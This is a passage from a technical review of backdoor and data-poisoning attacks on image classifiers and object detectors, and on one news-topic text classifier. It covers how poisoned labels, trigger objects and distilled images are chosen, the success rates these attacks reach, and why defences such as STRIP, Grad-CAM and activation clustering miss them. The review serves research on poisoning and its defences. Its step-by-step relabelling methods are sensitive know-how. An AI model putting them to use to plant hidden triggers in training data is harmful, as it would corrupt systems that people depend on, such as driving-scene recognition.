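Spectral Signatures flagged two thirds of the poisoned pictures. But when Wenger and colleagues removed the flagged pictures and retrained the models, the attack success rate fell by only 4% on average, because the remaining third of the poisoned pictures was enough to plant the backdoor.

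They consider SentiNet the more promising approach, although its score varied between triggers with a standard deviation of 18.5 points. It maps the parts of the picture that most influenced the prediction. If the model answers "guitar" and the map highlights the jeans, that suggests a backdoor. This works best when the trigger is one object in one place. With a trigger of three objects, the influence may be spread across the whole scene, and these tests did not cover that case.

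### A T-shirt that hides its wearer

Other researchers have used objects as triggers by taking their own photographs or altering existing ones. Earlier in 2022, in *Dangerous Cloak*, Ma, Li and colleagues planted a disappearing attack in object detectors, meant to make them miss anyone wearing a particular blue T-shirt. The shirt had a cartoon bear on the front and cost about $3.50 online. They filmed three volunteers in this and other shirts, took about 500 frames from the videos, and drew a box around everyone except the person in the blue shirt. These frames made up about 3% of the training set.

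The detectors were tested on 19 new videos of people who had not been in the training pictures. In the 16 of 17 main videos where the front of the blue shirt was visible, the attack success rate averaged 98 to 99% for three one-stage detectors, YOLOv3, YOLOv4 and CenterNet. Ordinary accuracy was practically unchanged. The videos contain about 11,800 frames, but neighbouring frames are almost identical at 60 frames per second, so the evidence amounts to only 19 separate scenes.

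The shirt was a trigger only when the colour and the bear appeared together. The detectors found the wearer when they turned around, hiding the bear. They also found people who wore the same bear on other colours, including two absent from the training pictures. Ma and colleagues had put correctly annotated black and yellow bear shirts into the training set, which probably taught the network not to treat the bear alone as a trigger. The mixed samples in the composite attack served a similar purpose.

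Leaving out the wearer's box had an average success rate of only 14% against the two-stage detector Faster R-CNN. Ma and colleagues' explanation is that the detector learns what counts as background from a random sample of the background boxes in each picture, and this sample rarely includes the boxes over the wearer. SSD does not pick its background boxes at random, so a missing annotation should have more effect there, although Ma and colleagues did not test this.

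To reach 94% with Faster R-CNN, they had to force boxes over the wearer into the background sample during training and add a loss term that made the wearer's features resemble those of a plain grey block. An annotator can't control training, so deleting boxes may be a much weaker attack on two-stage detectors at a similar poisoning rate.

The backdoor also still worked after some later training by a customer. When Ma and colleagues retrained the CenterNet model to also recognise elephants and stop signs, the backdoor's average success rate fell from 99% to 79%.

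### A mug seen from several angles

A mug on a desk can be near or far and face any direction. Liu, Qiao and colleagues (2026), in *DETOUR*, first showed that a fixed patch works poorly under such changes. They used the detector DETR, which compares all parts of the picture with one another and returns a fixed number of predictions, without non-maximum suppression. They trained it to report every object as a person when a patch was in the top left corner. The attack succeeded 85% of the time with the patch in that corner, but only 4% of the time when averaged over positions across the whole picture.

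They then photographed a mug from several angles and pasted it into COCO pictures at random sizes and positions. The success rate in the corner was again 85%, but the average over all positions rose to 83%. Across six attack goals, including disappearing and appearing attacks, the average over positions was 91%, compared with 21% for the fixed patch. The loss in ordinary accuracy depended on the goal. The mAP fell by 0.1 points when the goal was to make the detector report nonexistent objects of a chosen class, and by 7.8 points when the classes were random.

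So a detector can learn to respond to an object rather than to one arrangement of pixels, if the training pictures are varied enough. Ordinary photographs already have this variety, which helps an attacker who only relabels them. But Liu and colleagues assume a model supplier with full control over training, and they poisoned 30% of the pictures for misclassification and 70% for disappearance. They tested the backdoor by pasting the mug into COCO pictures, where its lighting and shadows don't match the scene, so the results don't show how well a real mug on a desk would work.

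### A tennis ball that is not in the training pictures

Dao, Doan and Wong (2026), in *Clean-Label Physical Backdoor Attacks with Data Distillation*, made a model classify a cat as a koala when the picture contained a tennis ball. The attacker altered 27 koala pictures in the training data, changing each pixel by at most 16 of the 255 brightness levels. The altered pictures contained no tennis ball, and all training labels were correct.

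To compute the changes, the attacker takes photographs of cats with tennis balls and calculates how a network's weights would move if it trained on them with the false label "koala". An optimisation then adjusts the koala pictures until training on them moves the weights in nearly the same direction. A victim who trains on these correctly labelled koalas gets much the same backdoor as if the cats had been mislabelled.

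This depends on knowing the victim's network. Pictures computed for ResNet18, a small network, gave a success rate of 81.5% on the same type of network but less than 1% on three others. Computing them for all four types at once raised the rates to 87–94% for three of the networks and 37% for the fourth. An attacker who falsifies labels does not need to compute anything from the network.

Dao and colleagues tested only classifiers with one label per picture, for animals and for faces. For the animals, they compared their attack with two others that use false labels, with all layers of the network retrained:

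| Attack | Tennis ball | Phone |
|---|---|---|
| Image of the object pasted onto cat pictures, false labels | 26.6% | 1.2% |
| Real photographs of cats with the object, false labels | 73.0% | 56.4% |
| Altered pictures of the target class, correct labels | 75.3% | 61.5% |

The test pictures were real photographs of cats with the object. Half had also been available for preparing the attacks, so the rates for new photographs may be lower. Even so, the first two rows show that about 30 real photographs with false labels planted a working backdoor, while the same number of pasted images mostly failed, probably because the network memorised the pasted image instead of learning what a tennis ball or a phone looks like in a room.

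## Relabelling street scenes: the first label-only backdoor with a co-occurrence trigger

Unlike Wenger and colleagues, Chen and colleagues (ICLR 2023) planted a backdoor without choosing the training photographs or classes. Each picture in their attack has several labels. The attacker counts how often classes occur together, picks one combination as the trigger, and changes one or two digits in the annotation of every picture that contains it. The customer then trains a multi-label classifier on these annotations in the usual way.

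The attack exploits the connections between objects that such classifiers learn anyway. In a summary for AI Singapore, a national research programme, Chen and colleagues give the example of a junction. Recognising a traffic light and a pedestrian should raise a model's estimate that a car is present, but should barely change its estimate for a handbag. Learning such connections reduces a classifier's errors, so training favours them. The attacker adds a false connection, that a scene with a person and a car has no traffic light.

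### Choosing a trigger from 80 classes

Any subset of COCO's 80 classes could in principle serve as a trigger, which gives 2^80, or about 1.2 × 10^24, possibilities. Chen and colleagues begin by limiting the length of the combination:

| Longest combination allowed | Number of candidates |
|---|---|
| 1 class | 80 |
| 2 classes | 3,240 |
| 3 classes | 85,400 |
| 4 classes | 1,666,980 |
| No limit | about 1.2 × 10^24 |

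Most of the long combinations are useless because no COCO picture contains more than 18 classes. The published algorithm starts from the full list of 2^80 combinations and removes the long ones, which no computer could do. An attacker can get the same result by counting the short combinations in each picture. A picture with five classes contains ten combinations of three, and one with 18 classes contains only 816.

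Next, the attacker drops every combination that is too rare or too common, because the combination's frequency sets the poisoning rate. The model doesn't learn the backdoor if the rate is too low, and the owner is more likely to notice the false labels if it is too high. A person, a car and a traffic light appear together in about 1.5% of the COCO training pictures, or roughly 1,200 of 80,000.

The attacker picks the final trigger from the remaining candidates by asking which error would do the most harm. There is no formula for this, so the attacker has to judge it from how the customer will use the model. In a self-driving car, for example, failing to detect a traffic light is more harmful than failing to detect a cake.

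Because every class has its own digit, the attacker can also use classes that regularly appear together, which Wenger and colleagues had to avoid.

### Choosing the class to hide or invent

For a disappearing attack, Chen and colleagues remove the trigger class that is least expected in the scene, so that an inspector is less likely to notice the gap. They measure this with a conditional probability:

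P(A | B) = (pictures containing both A and B) / (pictures containing B)

They define B as the appearance of the trigger. Taken literally, that would give a probability of 1 for every class in the trigger, so B has to mean the other trigger classes. Here is the calculation with invented counts, where 1,200 pictures contain all three objects:

| Class considered | Pictures with the other two classes | Pictures with all three | Probability |
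|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic light | 8,000 | 1,200 | 0.15 |
| Car | 2,000 | 1,200 | 0.60 |
| Person | 1,600 | 1,200 | 0.75 |

The traffic light has the lowest probability, and Chen and colleagues hid that class in COCO. For the person and car pair in the VOC datasets, they hid the car.

This choice also makes the backdoor easier to learn, because the false connection holds throughout the training set and most of the pictures that support it are correctly labelled. With the counts above, 6,800 pictures show a person and a car but no traffic light. Once the attacker relabels the other 1,200, all 8,000 pictures with a person and a car have a zero for the traffic light.

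In an appearing attack, the attacker adds the absent class that is most likely given the trigger, since an inspector would find that label plausible. When the trigger is person, car and traffic light, the added class is truck. A misclassification attack removes the least expected class and adds the most expected one.

### One annotation under three attacks

The table shows six of the 80 digits in the street scene's annotation. The other 74 are zeros and stay that way.

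| | Person | Car | Traffic light | Truck | Bus | Handbag |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct annotation | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Disappearing: hide the traffic light | 1 | 1 | **0** | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Appearing: invent a truck | 1 | 1 | 1 | **1** | 1 | 1 |
| Misclassification: car becomes truck | 1 | **0** | 1 | **1** | 1 | 1 |
| Misclassification: traffic light becomes truck | 1 | 1 | **0** | **1** | 1 | 1 |

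Chen and colleagues illustrate misclassification with a car that is classified as a truck, but in their experiment they removed the traffic light label and added a truck label. The classifier's output doesn't include positions, so it doesn't link the new truck to the missing traffic light.

Relabelling takes one pass through the annotations. The attacker changes the chosen digits in the annotation of each picture that contains all the trigger classes, and leaves the other annotations alone. The shape, size and position of the objects don't matter, so a car parked in the distance counts as much as one in the foreground.

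### Why longer triggers work less well

The model must learn to leave out traffic lights only when a person and a car are also there. In the poisoned training set, pictures that show a traffic light fall into four groups:

| Person | Car | Label for the traffic light |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | 0 (false) |
| Yes | No | 1 |
| No | Yes | 1 |
| No | No | 1 |

A picture with a traffic light and a car but no person has the opposite label from a triggered picture, even though the two look similar. The model has to tell them apart by the person, who may take up only a few pixels.

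If a trigger has k classes, one of which is the class to hide, the other k − 1 can be present or absent in 2^(k−1) combinations. Only the combination with all of them present gets the false label, and the correctly labelled groups counteract the backdoor. There is one such group for a trigger of two classes, three for a trigger of three, as in the table, and 31 for a trigger of six. Some of these groups may be empty in a real collection, but the pictures that lack just one trigger object are the hardest to distinguish from those that contain the whole trigger.

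Chen and colleagues tested this with five triggers, each a combination of two to six COCO classes. For each trigger, they relabelled 280 pictures, about 0.35% of the training set, and trained the ML-Decoder classifier. The attack success rate fell as the triggers included more classes. They attribute this to correctly labelled pictures that contain only part of the combination, which pull the model's predictions back towards the correct labels.

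The explanation is plausible, but the test doesn't separate it from other possible causes. Each trigger length used a different set of objects, and some objects are harder to recognise than others. A longer trigger also gives the model more objects to miss. If it recognised each of five objects 90% of the time, independently of the others, it would recognise all five in 59% of the scenes.

### Six backdoored classifiers

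Chen and colleagues trained two kinds of classifier, ML-Decoder and ML-GCN, on each of three image collections. VOC07 has about 9,900 pictures and VOC12 about 11,000, both in 20 classes, and COCO has about 122,000 in 80. ML-Decoder uses attention to give more weight to the parts of the picture that matter most for each class. ML-GCN uses a graph of the connections between classes, so evidence for one class can change the score of another.

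For the two VOC datasets, the trigger was a person and a car, the attack hid the car, and the poisoning rate was 5%. For COCO, the trigger was a person, a car and a traffic light, the attack hid the traffic light, and the rate was 1.5%. The evaluation used the version of each model with the highest mAP on clean validation images, since a customer would normally keep the most accurate version.

| Collection | Classifier | mAP, clean model | mAP, backdoored model | Clean model's error on trigger scenes | ASR | Share of all trigger scenes newly wrong |
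|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| VOC07 | ML-Decoder | 95.2 | 93.7 | 9.4% | 88.1% | 80% |
| VOC07 | ML-GCN | 90.8 | 89.9 | 23.6% | 93.8% | 72% |
| VOC12 | ML-Decoder | 95.0 | 93.5 | 10.4% | 85.5% | 77% |
| VOC12 | ML-GCN | 90.1 | 89.2 | 27.8% | 85.0% | 61% |
| COCO | ML-Decoder | 90.0 | 89.5 | 9.6% | 89.1% | 81% |
| COCO | ML-GCN | 82.6 | 82.3 | 36.6% | 96.1% | 61% |

The 98% attack success rate in the paper's abstract is the highest that any model reached during training (98.2%, for ML-GCN on COCO). The version of that model with the best mAP, which a customer would keep, had a rate of 96.1%.

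Chen and colleagues allowed for the clean model's errors by measuring the ASR only on trigger scenes that it had classified correctly. The 96.1% for ML-GCN on COCO therefore covers only the 63.4% of trigger scenes in which the clean model had detected the light. The last column of the table multiplies the two percentages, which here gives 61% of all trigger scenes.

As a share of all trigger scenes, the backdoor added more errors to ML-Decoder than to ML-GCN in all three collections. Chen and colleagues, however, consider ML-GCN more vulnerable. They suspect that its graph makes a missing traffic light plausible, because people and cars appear together more often without a light than with one. But the clean ML-GCN model already missed the light in more than a third of the scenes, which left fewer scenes where the backdoor could add an error.

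Even these shares may be slightly too high, because a second clean model, trained separately, would also have missed lights in a few of the scenes that the first one got right.

### What the average accuracy hides

The mAP fell by at most 1.5 points, which Chen and colleagues take as evidence that the owner could hardly notice the attack from the model's performance. But mAP is an average over classes, so if ML-Decoder's 0.5-point fall on COCO, which has 80 classes, came entirely from traffic lights, the average precision for traffic lights fell by 0.5 × 80 = 40 points. The same calculation for the 1.5-point fall on VOC07, which has 20 classes, gives 30 points for cars.

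Chen and colleagues don't report scores for each class, but Xu, Yang and colleagues (2025) re-ran the attack with its official code in *Breaking the Stealth-Potency Trade-off in Clean-Image Backdoors with Generative Trigger Optimization*. The attacked class scored 74.8 on VOC07 and 72.6 on VOC12, about 20 points lower than normal, while the average over all classes stayed above 91. An owner who checked each class would have good reason to look more closely at that one.

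Xu and colleagues also tried every combination of labels that occurred in 4 to 6% of the pictures, instead of a single trigger. The ASR averaged 87.5% on VOC07 and 85.2% on VOC12, with standard deviations of 14.2 and 13.0 points. These averages are close to the original results for ML-Decoder, so the person and the car do not seem to have been an unusually lucky choice. The comparison is loose, because Xu and colleagues replaced one class with another instead of only hiding it. The large spread means an attacker can't count on any particular combination to work.

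The attack also affected precision, the share of reported classes that are really in the pictures, and recall, the share of classes in the pictures that the model reports. For ML-Decoder on VOC07, overall recall fell from 92.4% to 87.8% while precision rose from 91.8% to 93.1%, as one would expect of a model that leaves out cars. On COCO, ML-Decoder's recall rose slightly instead, perhaps because one class among 80 has too little effect on the overall figure.

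### Poisoning rates and the other two effects

To find out how many pictures the attacker needs, Chen and colleagues compared five triggers of equal length that occurred at different frequencies. The ASR rose with the poisoning rate while the mAP stayed steady, and they concluded that 1.5% is enough. Because they couldn't vary the rate without changing the trigger, some of the rise in ASR may come from the objects.

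The backdoor does not require unusually long training. For ML-Decoder on COCO, the ASR levelled off in the same epoch (pass through the training data) as ordinary accuracy, so an owner who stops training once accuracy stops improving would still get the backdoor. ML-Decoder starts from a network already trained on general images, and its mAP reached 80% after one epoch.

All six models in the table above have disappearing backdoors. There is less evidence for appearing and misclassification attacks. Chen and colleagues trained one ML-Decoder model for each on COCO, relabelling 1.4% of the training pictures. They present the results as training curves and describe both accuracy and attack success as satisfactory.

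Chen and colleagues also conclude that the backdoor evades seven existing defences. Lee, Tsai and colleagues (2024), in *Defending against Clean-Image Backdoor Attack in Multi-Label Classification*, have since designed a defence specifically for this attack. It resets part of the network's weights and fine-tunes the model.

### A television in the corner and a topic code

Chen and colleagues also tested whether an attacker who can add pictures could use objects that rarely appear together. They took 231 pictures of only cars and 83 of only television monitors from VOC12. They pasted a television into the top left corner of each car picture, at a ninth of the picture's size, and labelled the result only "tvmonitor". The poisoning rate was 4%. The model left out the car in 91.8% of test pictures made the same way.

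They conclude that an attacker with this ability can use any trigger, but one pair of objects is weak evidence for such a broad claim. The test also has the problem that Lin and colleagues solved with their mixed samples. The television was always in the same corner at the same size, with a visible edge around it, so the model may have learned to respond to any pasted rectangle, which would make this an ordinary patch trigger. A test with real photographs of cars and televisions, or with other objects pasted in the same corner, could have shown whether it had.

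Chen and colleagues also tested the attack on text, using Reuters Corpus Volume I, which contains more than 800,000 news stories, each labelled with one or more of 103 topics. The trigger was the combination of the topic codes M141, M14 and MCAT, and the attack removed MCAT from the model's output. With 5% of the training stories relabelled, it succeeded 91.6% of the time.

This shows that the method is not limited to images, but it is a weak test of a combination. M141 is a subtopic of M14, which is a subtopic of MCAT, the code for markets, so any story coded M141 also belongs to the other two topics. The model only had to learn to drop the broad topic whenever it recognised the narrow one, with none of the conflicting examples that make the traffic light difficult.

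### From classifiers to object detectors

All the image experiments by Chen and colleagues used multi-label classifiers. They write that the method extends seamlessly to object detection but leave fuller tests to future work. An annotator could delete the boxes around traffic lights, but a detector might not learn the rule if, as Lin and colleagues argue without testing, it classifies each object independently.

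Zhao, Lang and colleagues (2025), in *CIS-BA*, put a label-only attack on detectors to the test. They used COCO and the same scene as Lin and colleagues, a person holding an umbrella overhead, but their attacker has no control over training. The rule for the boxes has three conditions:

- The top of the person's box lies between the top and the bottom of the umbrella's.
- The left edge of the person's box lies between the umbrella's left and right edges.
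- The right edge of the person's box does too.

Such a pair appeared in 1,779 of the 118,287 training pictures (1.5%). In one version of the attack, Zhao and colleagues changed the person's class to "stop sign", and in another they deleted the person's box. They then trained the detectors YOLOv3 for 10 epochs and YOLOv8 for 15, starting from the developers' pretrained weights and keeping all the default settings except the batch size. The mAP at an overlap threshold of 0.5 fell by at most 0.9 points.

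For the attack tests they filmed nine videos with 17,100 frames. Six kept the umbrella overhead while the light, distance and viewing angle changed:

| Detector and effect | ASR, umbrella held steadily overhead | ASR, umbrella moving | False alarms, umbrella outside the rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| YOLOv3, person becomes stop sign | 99.7% | 98.0% | 1.1% |
| YOLOv3, person disappears | 99.7% | 95.4% | 0.5% |
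| YOLOv8, person becomes stop sign | 99.2% | 96.6% | 3.9% |
| YOLOv8, person disappears | 98.8% | 95.9% | 1.6% |

The last two columns come from the other three videos, where the person moved the umbrella in and out of the position the rule describes. False alarms are frames where the backdoor acted although the boxes didn't satisfy the rule. They were rare on average but reached 11% for YOLOv8 in one video, mostly in frames that only just failed a condition. As with the T-shirt videos, the number of separate scenes (nine here) matters more than the number of frames.

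Zhao and colleagues showed that an annotator can plant a co-occurrence backdoor in an object detector by changing only the labels, at least for two objects that touch. The composite attack had left this question open. The attack by Zhao and colleagues became reliable once the poisoning rate exceeded 0.9%. They could also make the detector get both the person and the umbrella wrong at once, with success rates of 95 to 100%.

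The researchers did not try to hide a third object. In their tests, the detector misclassifies or misses only the person and the umbrella, whose bounding boxes overlap, so most of the visual information it needs is nearby. A traffic light high above a junction, with a pedestrian on the far pavement, would be a harder case.

YOLOv3's internal scores give some indication of how much the distance between trigger objects matters. The detector scores boxes on several grids. On the 40×40 grid, the cells over the person with the umbrella had a high score for "stop sign", while the cells over two other people did not. The finer 80×80 grid showed no such effect. Zhao and colleagues think that its cells draw on too small a part of the picture to cover both objects. If they are right, a backdoor whose trigger objects are far apart should work better on coarse grids, which handle large objects, than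 on fine ones, which handle small objects such as traffic lights. Nobody has tested this prediction, although Cheng and colleagues also trained detectors with co-occurrence backdoors to evaluate ODSCAN.

Zhao and colleagues report that three defences failed against their attack, though the strength of their evidence varies. They ran Detector Cleanse, which overlays a suspicious box with features of other classes and checks whether the prediction changes as it should. On 30 triggered pictures, it detected 16.7% of the misclassifications and 3.3% of the disappearances. They also examined maps of the regions that influenced the detector and found nothing unusual in their examples. They only argue that DJANGO, a scanner that searches for a small trigger pattern, must fail because their trigger is not a pattern.

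### Label-only attacks with an added pattern

*Label Poisoning is All You Need* (Jha, Hayase and Oh, 2023) points out that when each picture has only one label, Chen and colleagues' method amounts to picking random pictures of one class and giving them the label of another. That mostly makes the model confuse the two classes. Jha and colleagues instead chose a trigger in advance, such as a faint wave pattern over the whole picture, and looked for false labels that would make a model respond to it, even though the pattern appears in none of the training pictures.

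Their attack, FLIP, starts with an ordinary backdoor. The attacker trains "expert" models on pictures that do contain the pattern and saves their weights at many points along the way. From a saved point θ, the attacker computes two training steps. One uses the expert's pictures, including those with the pattern, and leads to the weights θ′. The other uses only clean pictures with adjustable labels and leads to φ′. The attacker then adjusts the labels to reduce

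‖θ′ − φ′‖² / ‖θ′ − θ‖²

Suppose a model has two weights, both starting at 0, and the expert's step moves them to (3, 4). If training on clean pictures with correct labels moves them to (0, 1), the value is (3² + 3²) / (3² + 4²) = 18/25 = 0.72. If training on the same pictures with adjusted labels moves them to (3, 3), the value is 1/25 = 0.04, which means the adjusted labels make clean pictures change the model almost as the pattern would have.

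At this stage the labels are mixtures, such as 60% truck and 40% deer, and an annotator has to choose one class. FLIP therefore ranks the pictures by how far the strongest wrong class exceeds the correct one and changes the labels at the top of the list. For CIFAR-10, with a ResNet-32 network and trucks as the class under attack, the results were:

| Labels changed | Share of the training set | Ordinary accuracy | Accuracy lost | ASR |
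|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 92.38% | – | 0.1% |
| 150 | 0.3% | 92.26% | 0.12 points | 12.4% |
| 300 | 0.6% | 92.09% | 0.29 points | 54.9% |
| 500 | 1% | 91.73% | 0.65 points | 87.2% |
| 1,000 | 2% | 90.68% | 1.70 points | 99.4% |
| 1,500 | 3% | 89.87% | 2.51 points | 99.8% |

Random relabelling needed about ten times as many false labels for a comparable effect. But FLIP did not work with every trigger. When the trigger was only three altered pixels, the ASR was 29.9% with 1,500 false labels.

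Dey and Islam (2026), in *Space Over Statistic, Retraining Over Ranking*, repeated the test with the wave pattern and got nearly the same result, an ASR of 99.7% at an accuracy of 89.5%. With small patches of black and white pixels as the trigger, their ASR was only 32.4%, compared with the 99.9% that Jha and colleagues had reported.

Dey and Islam also tried to find the false labels before training, by checking whether each picture has the same label as the pictures most similar to it. The result depends on how the defender measures similarity. For dogs relabelled as cats, the check scored 0.55 (0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect) with features from a model trained on the false labels, and 0.97 with features from DINOv2, a public network trained without the collection's labels. A related check compares each picture's DINOv2 features with the average for its class. For one pair of classes, using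 it to delete 6% of the pictures removed the backdoor completely. For three harder pairs, about a quarter of the attack's success remained. These checks assume one label per picture. A street scene resembles other street scenes in many ways, and it is unclear how well comparing them would detect one missing traffic-light label.

### Triggers found in the pictures

In *Clean-image Backdoor Attacks*, the trigger is a high weighted sum of the pixel values in a square at the bottom right corner of the image. For CIFAR-10, the square measures 3×3 pixels. Four pixels with values of 0.2, 0.6, 0.4 and 0.9 and weights of 1, −1, 0.5 and 2, for example, give a score of 0.2 − 0.6 + 0.2 + 1.8 = 1.6. The attacker sets a cut-off so that exactly the desired share of pictures scores above it, then relabels those pictures. The attacker can therefore choose the poisoning rate freely, which isn't possible when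 the trigger is a combination of objects.

Later pictures can have a high score by chance, or the attacker can raise it with a faint change to the corner. The paper measures the two cases separately, with 5% of the labels changed:

| Collection | Network | ASR, score high by chance | ASR, score raised by the attacker |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | ResNet20 | 89.9% | 48.2% |
| CIFAR-10 | SimpleViT | 62.7% | 39.1% |
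| MNIST (handwritten digits) | Two-layer network | 61.1% | 76.6% |

On CIFAR-10, the backdoor worked better on untouched pictures than on altered ones. When the attacker relabelled only 2% of the pictures, untouched pictures with a naturally high score often still activated it, but more than half of the altered ones did not. This weakens the paper's objection to co-occurrence triggers, since adding its own trigger to a picture was unreliable.

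Xu and colleagues' method, GCB, uses a neural network to find the property. It trains a generator to redraw a picture in one of two ways, depending on a switch. A second network is trained to distinguish the results from real photographs, which keeps them realistic. A third is trained to recognise the switch's position, which makes the two versions easier to tell apart. All three also receive the picture's true class, to encourage a difference unrelated to the class. For most collections, the difference involved colour.

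The third network then scores the real training pictures, and the attacker relabels those that most resemble the switched-on version. To activate the backdoor later, the attacker runs a picture through the generator with the switch on. This trigger is much less likely to occur by accident than one in a street scene, since somebody has to process the picture before the model receives it.

### The cost of false labels

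In the AAAI 2026 version of the paper, Xu and colleagues compare GCB with earlier label-only attacks on six datasets. On average, GCB changed 0.5% of the labels, reached an ASR of 92.1% and lowered accuracy by 0.6 points. One earlier attack changed 10% of the labels, reached an ASR of 50.9% and lowered accuracy by 8.6 points.

They attribute the loss to the trigger occurring naturally. If 3% of the training pictures have some feature and the attacker relabels them, about 3% of ordinary test pictures will have it too. A backdoored model gets those pictures wrong even when no attacker is involved. The conference version calls the loss "directly proportional" to the poisoning rate. A later extended version weakens this to an association observed in experiments and notes that the loss also depends on the rule the model has learned.

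The weaker wording fits the FLIP results better, because accuracy fell further with more false labels but not at a constant rate. It fell by 0.12 points when 0.3% of the labels were false, or 0.4 points for each percent relabelled, and by more than 0.8 points for each percent when 2% or 3% were false.

Chen and colleagues, by contrast, found that the mAP stayed steady as the poisoning rate rose. The two findings are compatible, because hiding a traffic light changes one of a picture's 80 labels and leaves the others correct, whereas a false label in a single-label dataset makes the whole annotation wrong.

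The same trade-off appears when Xu and colleagues apply GCB to multi-label pictures. With 5% of the VOC07 pictures relabelled, GCB's ASR was 67.5%, 20 points lower than that of Chen and colleagues' attack, but the attacked class kept a score of 93.5, whereas Chen and colleagues' attack reduced it to 74.8. FLIP also harms the attacked class. In Xu and colleagues' tests on CIFAR-10, it lowered accuracy by 1.7 points on average, but by as much as 13.3 points for the class under attack.

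## Seven defences tried on the relabelled street scenes, and why they missed the trigger

Chen and colleagues write that their backdoor can evade all the popular detection methods, and discuss seven defences to support this. They tested six of these on classifiers trained with falsified COCO labels and dismissed the seventh by argument alone. Most of the seven came from work on patch triggers in classifiers that assign one label per picture, so some of the tests don't measure quite what the defences' inventors intended.

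### Trigger synthesis, dismissed without an experiment

Trigger synthesis, also called trigger inversion, is the search that Neural Cleanse performs. It assumes that some small pattern produces the backdoor's effect on almost any picture. Chen and colleagues did not run a scan. They argue that these methods cannot be applied because their attack adds no pattern to any image, so there is nothing to recover.

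The argument is partly convincing, because the person and the car can have any size, colour and position, so no single arrangement of pixels is the trigger. Neural Cleanse had already missed the composite backdoors of Lin and colleagues, which also used ordinary objects as triggers.

But a scanner only needs to find a pattern with the same effect as the attacker's trigger, whereas the argument assumes it must find the trigger itself. The network responds to internal features that people and cars produce, and a small artificial pattern might also produce them. Neural Cleanse often recovered patterns much smaller than the patches the attacker had planted, and these were still enough to expose the models. Only a search can show whether such a pattern exists for a co-occurrence backdoor and whether clean models lack one. In ODSCAN, Cheng and colleagues later adapted trigger inversion to object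 detectors.

### STRIP: fifty pictures laid over one

Gao, Xu and colleagues (2019), in *STRIP*, check each picture that a deployed model receives. They assume that the trigger works on any input, and therefore keeps working when another picture is laid over it. The defender blends the incoming picture with, say, 100 others and computes the entropy of the model's output for each blend:

H = −Σ yᵢ log₂ yᵢ

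Here yᵢ is the share the model assigns to class i. Shares of 50%, 25% and 25% have an entropy of 1.5, while shares of 99% and 1% have an entropy of 0.08. When a handwritten 8 is blended with a 5, a 3 and a 0, the predictions vary and are uncertain, so the average entropy is high. If the 8 has a patch that triggers the label 7, the model confidently predicts 7 every time, and the average is close to zero.

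The defender can set the threshold using clean pictures alone. In one test on CIFAR-10, clean pictures had a mean entropy of 0.97 with a standard deviation of 0.30. A threshold of 0.28 rejected 1% of the clean pictures and all 2,000 triggered ones.

Chen and colleagues blended one COCO picture of a person, a car and a traffic light with 50 clean pictures, then ran the blends through an ML-Decoder classifier with a disappearing backdoor. They counted how often the model reported each class, and the traffic light did not stand out. The model still detected people and cars in many of the blends, so the trigger survived the blending and the backdoor kept the model from reporting the traffic light.

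They expected a successful defence to destroy the trigger and restore the traffic light to the output, whereas STRIP, by Gao and colleagues, relies on the trigger surviving, because the constant answer reveals it. Here the constant answer was a missing traffic light. A defender who doesn't know that the picture contains one would find nothing odd, since most of the 80 classes are missing from any given output.

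An appearing backdoor would have made a better test, because a truck reported in nearly all 50 blends would look much like the constant "7". The test also used only one picture, which is too few to estimate a detection rate.

A co-occurrence trigger depends on what else the picture shows. The STRIP paper had already excluded a similar case, a patch that works only on certain classes. In its test of a patch that affected seven of the ten CIFAR-10 classes, the entropies of clean and triggered pictures still differed, but a defender would have needed examples of triggered pictures to use the difference.

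### Heat maps that point at the traffic light

Grad-CAM draws a heat map of the regions that raise a model's score for a chosen class. It weights each feature map in a late layer by how strongly it affects that score, adds up the weighted maps, and keeps only the positive values. SentiNet, the defence that Wenger and colleagues found promising against jeans as a trigger, uses such maps to find a suspicious region, then pastes it onto other pictures to see whether the model gets those wrong too. SentiNet assumes that the trigger is a compact region that dominates the prediction.

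Chen and colleagues inspected the maps but did not paste the regions elsewhere. For the disappearing backdoor, the map for "traffic light" lay over the light in the main example and five more pictures. They conclude that the model's decision about the light depends on the light's pixels and not on the person and the car. For the appearing backdoor, the map for the invented truck lay mostly over the car.

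The map doesn't support the conclusion about the light. In this backdoor, the person and the car should lower the traffic-light score. Suppose the light's region contributes +5 to the score and the person's region contributes −6. Grad-CAM discards negative values, so its map shows the light and leaves the person blank, even though the person's effect on the score is larger. A map of the regions that lower the score might have revealed the trigger.

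The truck map fell on one of the trigger objects, but cars and trucks look alike, so a defender would probably take this for an ordinary mistake.

### Activation clustering: 56% and 44%

In *Detecting Backdoor Attacks on Deep Neural Networks by Activation Clustering*, Chen, Carvalho and colleagues (2018) look for false labels in the training data. They assume that a model gives the same answer to correctly and falsely labelled pictures for different reasons, which show up in the last hidden layer. For each label, they reduce each picture's activations in that layer to ten numbers and split the pictures into two clusters. When 15% of the pictures labelled as a given handwritten digit were poisoned, the clusters contained 85% and 15% of the pictures. Clean digit classes split more evenly, from 53/47 to 70/30.

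This method groups pictures by label, and a disappearing attack removes that label, so Chen and colleagues instead tested an appearing attack, which makes the model detect trucks that aren't there. The training pictures labelled "truck" split into clusters of 56% and 44%, much like a clean class. Nothing in the plots distinguished "truck" from televisions and dogs, which the attack did not involve.

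The attacker's choice of false label helps to explain this. Chen, Carvalho and colleagues think their method works because a poisoned picture still resembles its original class, as a stop sign with a sticker still resembles a stop sign. But the street scenes falsely labelled "truck" resemble scenes with real trucks, because the attacker picked "truck" as the class most likely to appear there. A multi-label classifier also has to represent everything else in the scene, so the main division among pictures labelled "truck" might be between, say, city streets and motorways, with false labels in both groups.

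However, cluster size is a weak test, and Chen and colleagues don't report how many of the false labels each cluster contained. The method's inventors instead recommend retraining the model without one cluster, using it to classify the removed pictures, and dividing the number that get their training label by the number that get the most common other label. A ratio below 1 indicates poisoning. For the digit 0, the ratio was 0.01 in a poisoned class and 15.18 in a clean one. This check might have exposed the trucks, but only if most of the false labels were in the same cluster.

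Activation clustering has trouble with other triggers that nobody stamped on the training data. *Backdoor Vulnerabilities in Normally Trained Deep Learning Models* (2022) applied it to triggers discovered in models that no one had attacked. Sets with triggered pictures separated into clusters no better than clean sets, and many clean sets separated better.

### Fine-tuning on 5,000 clean pictures

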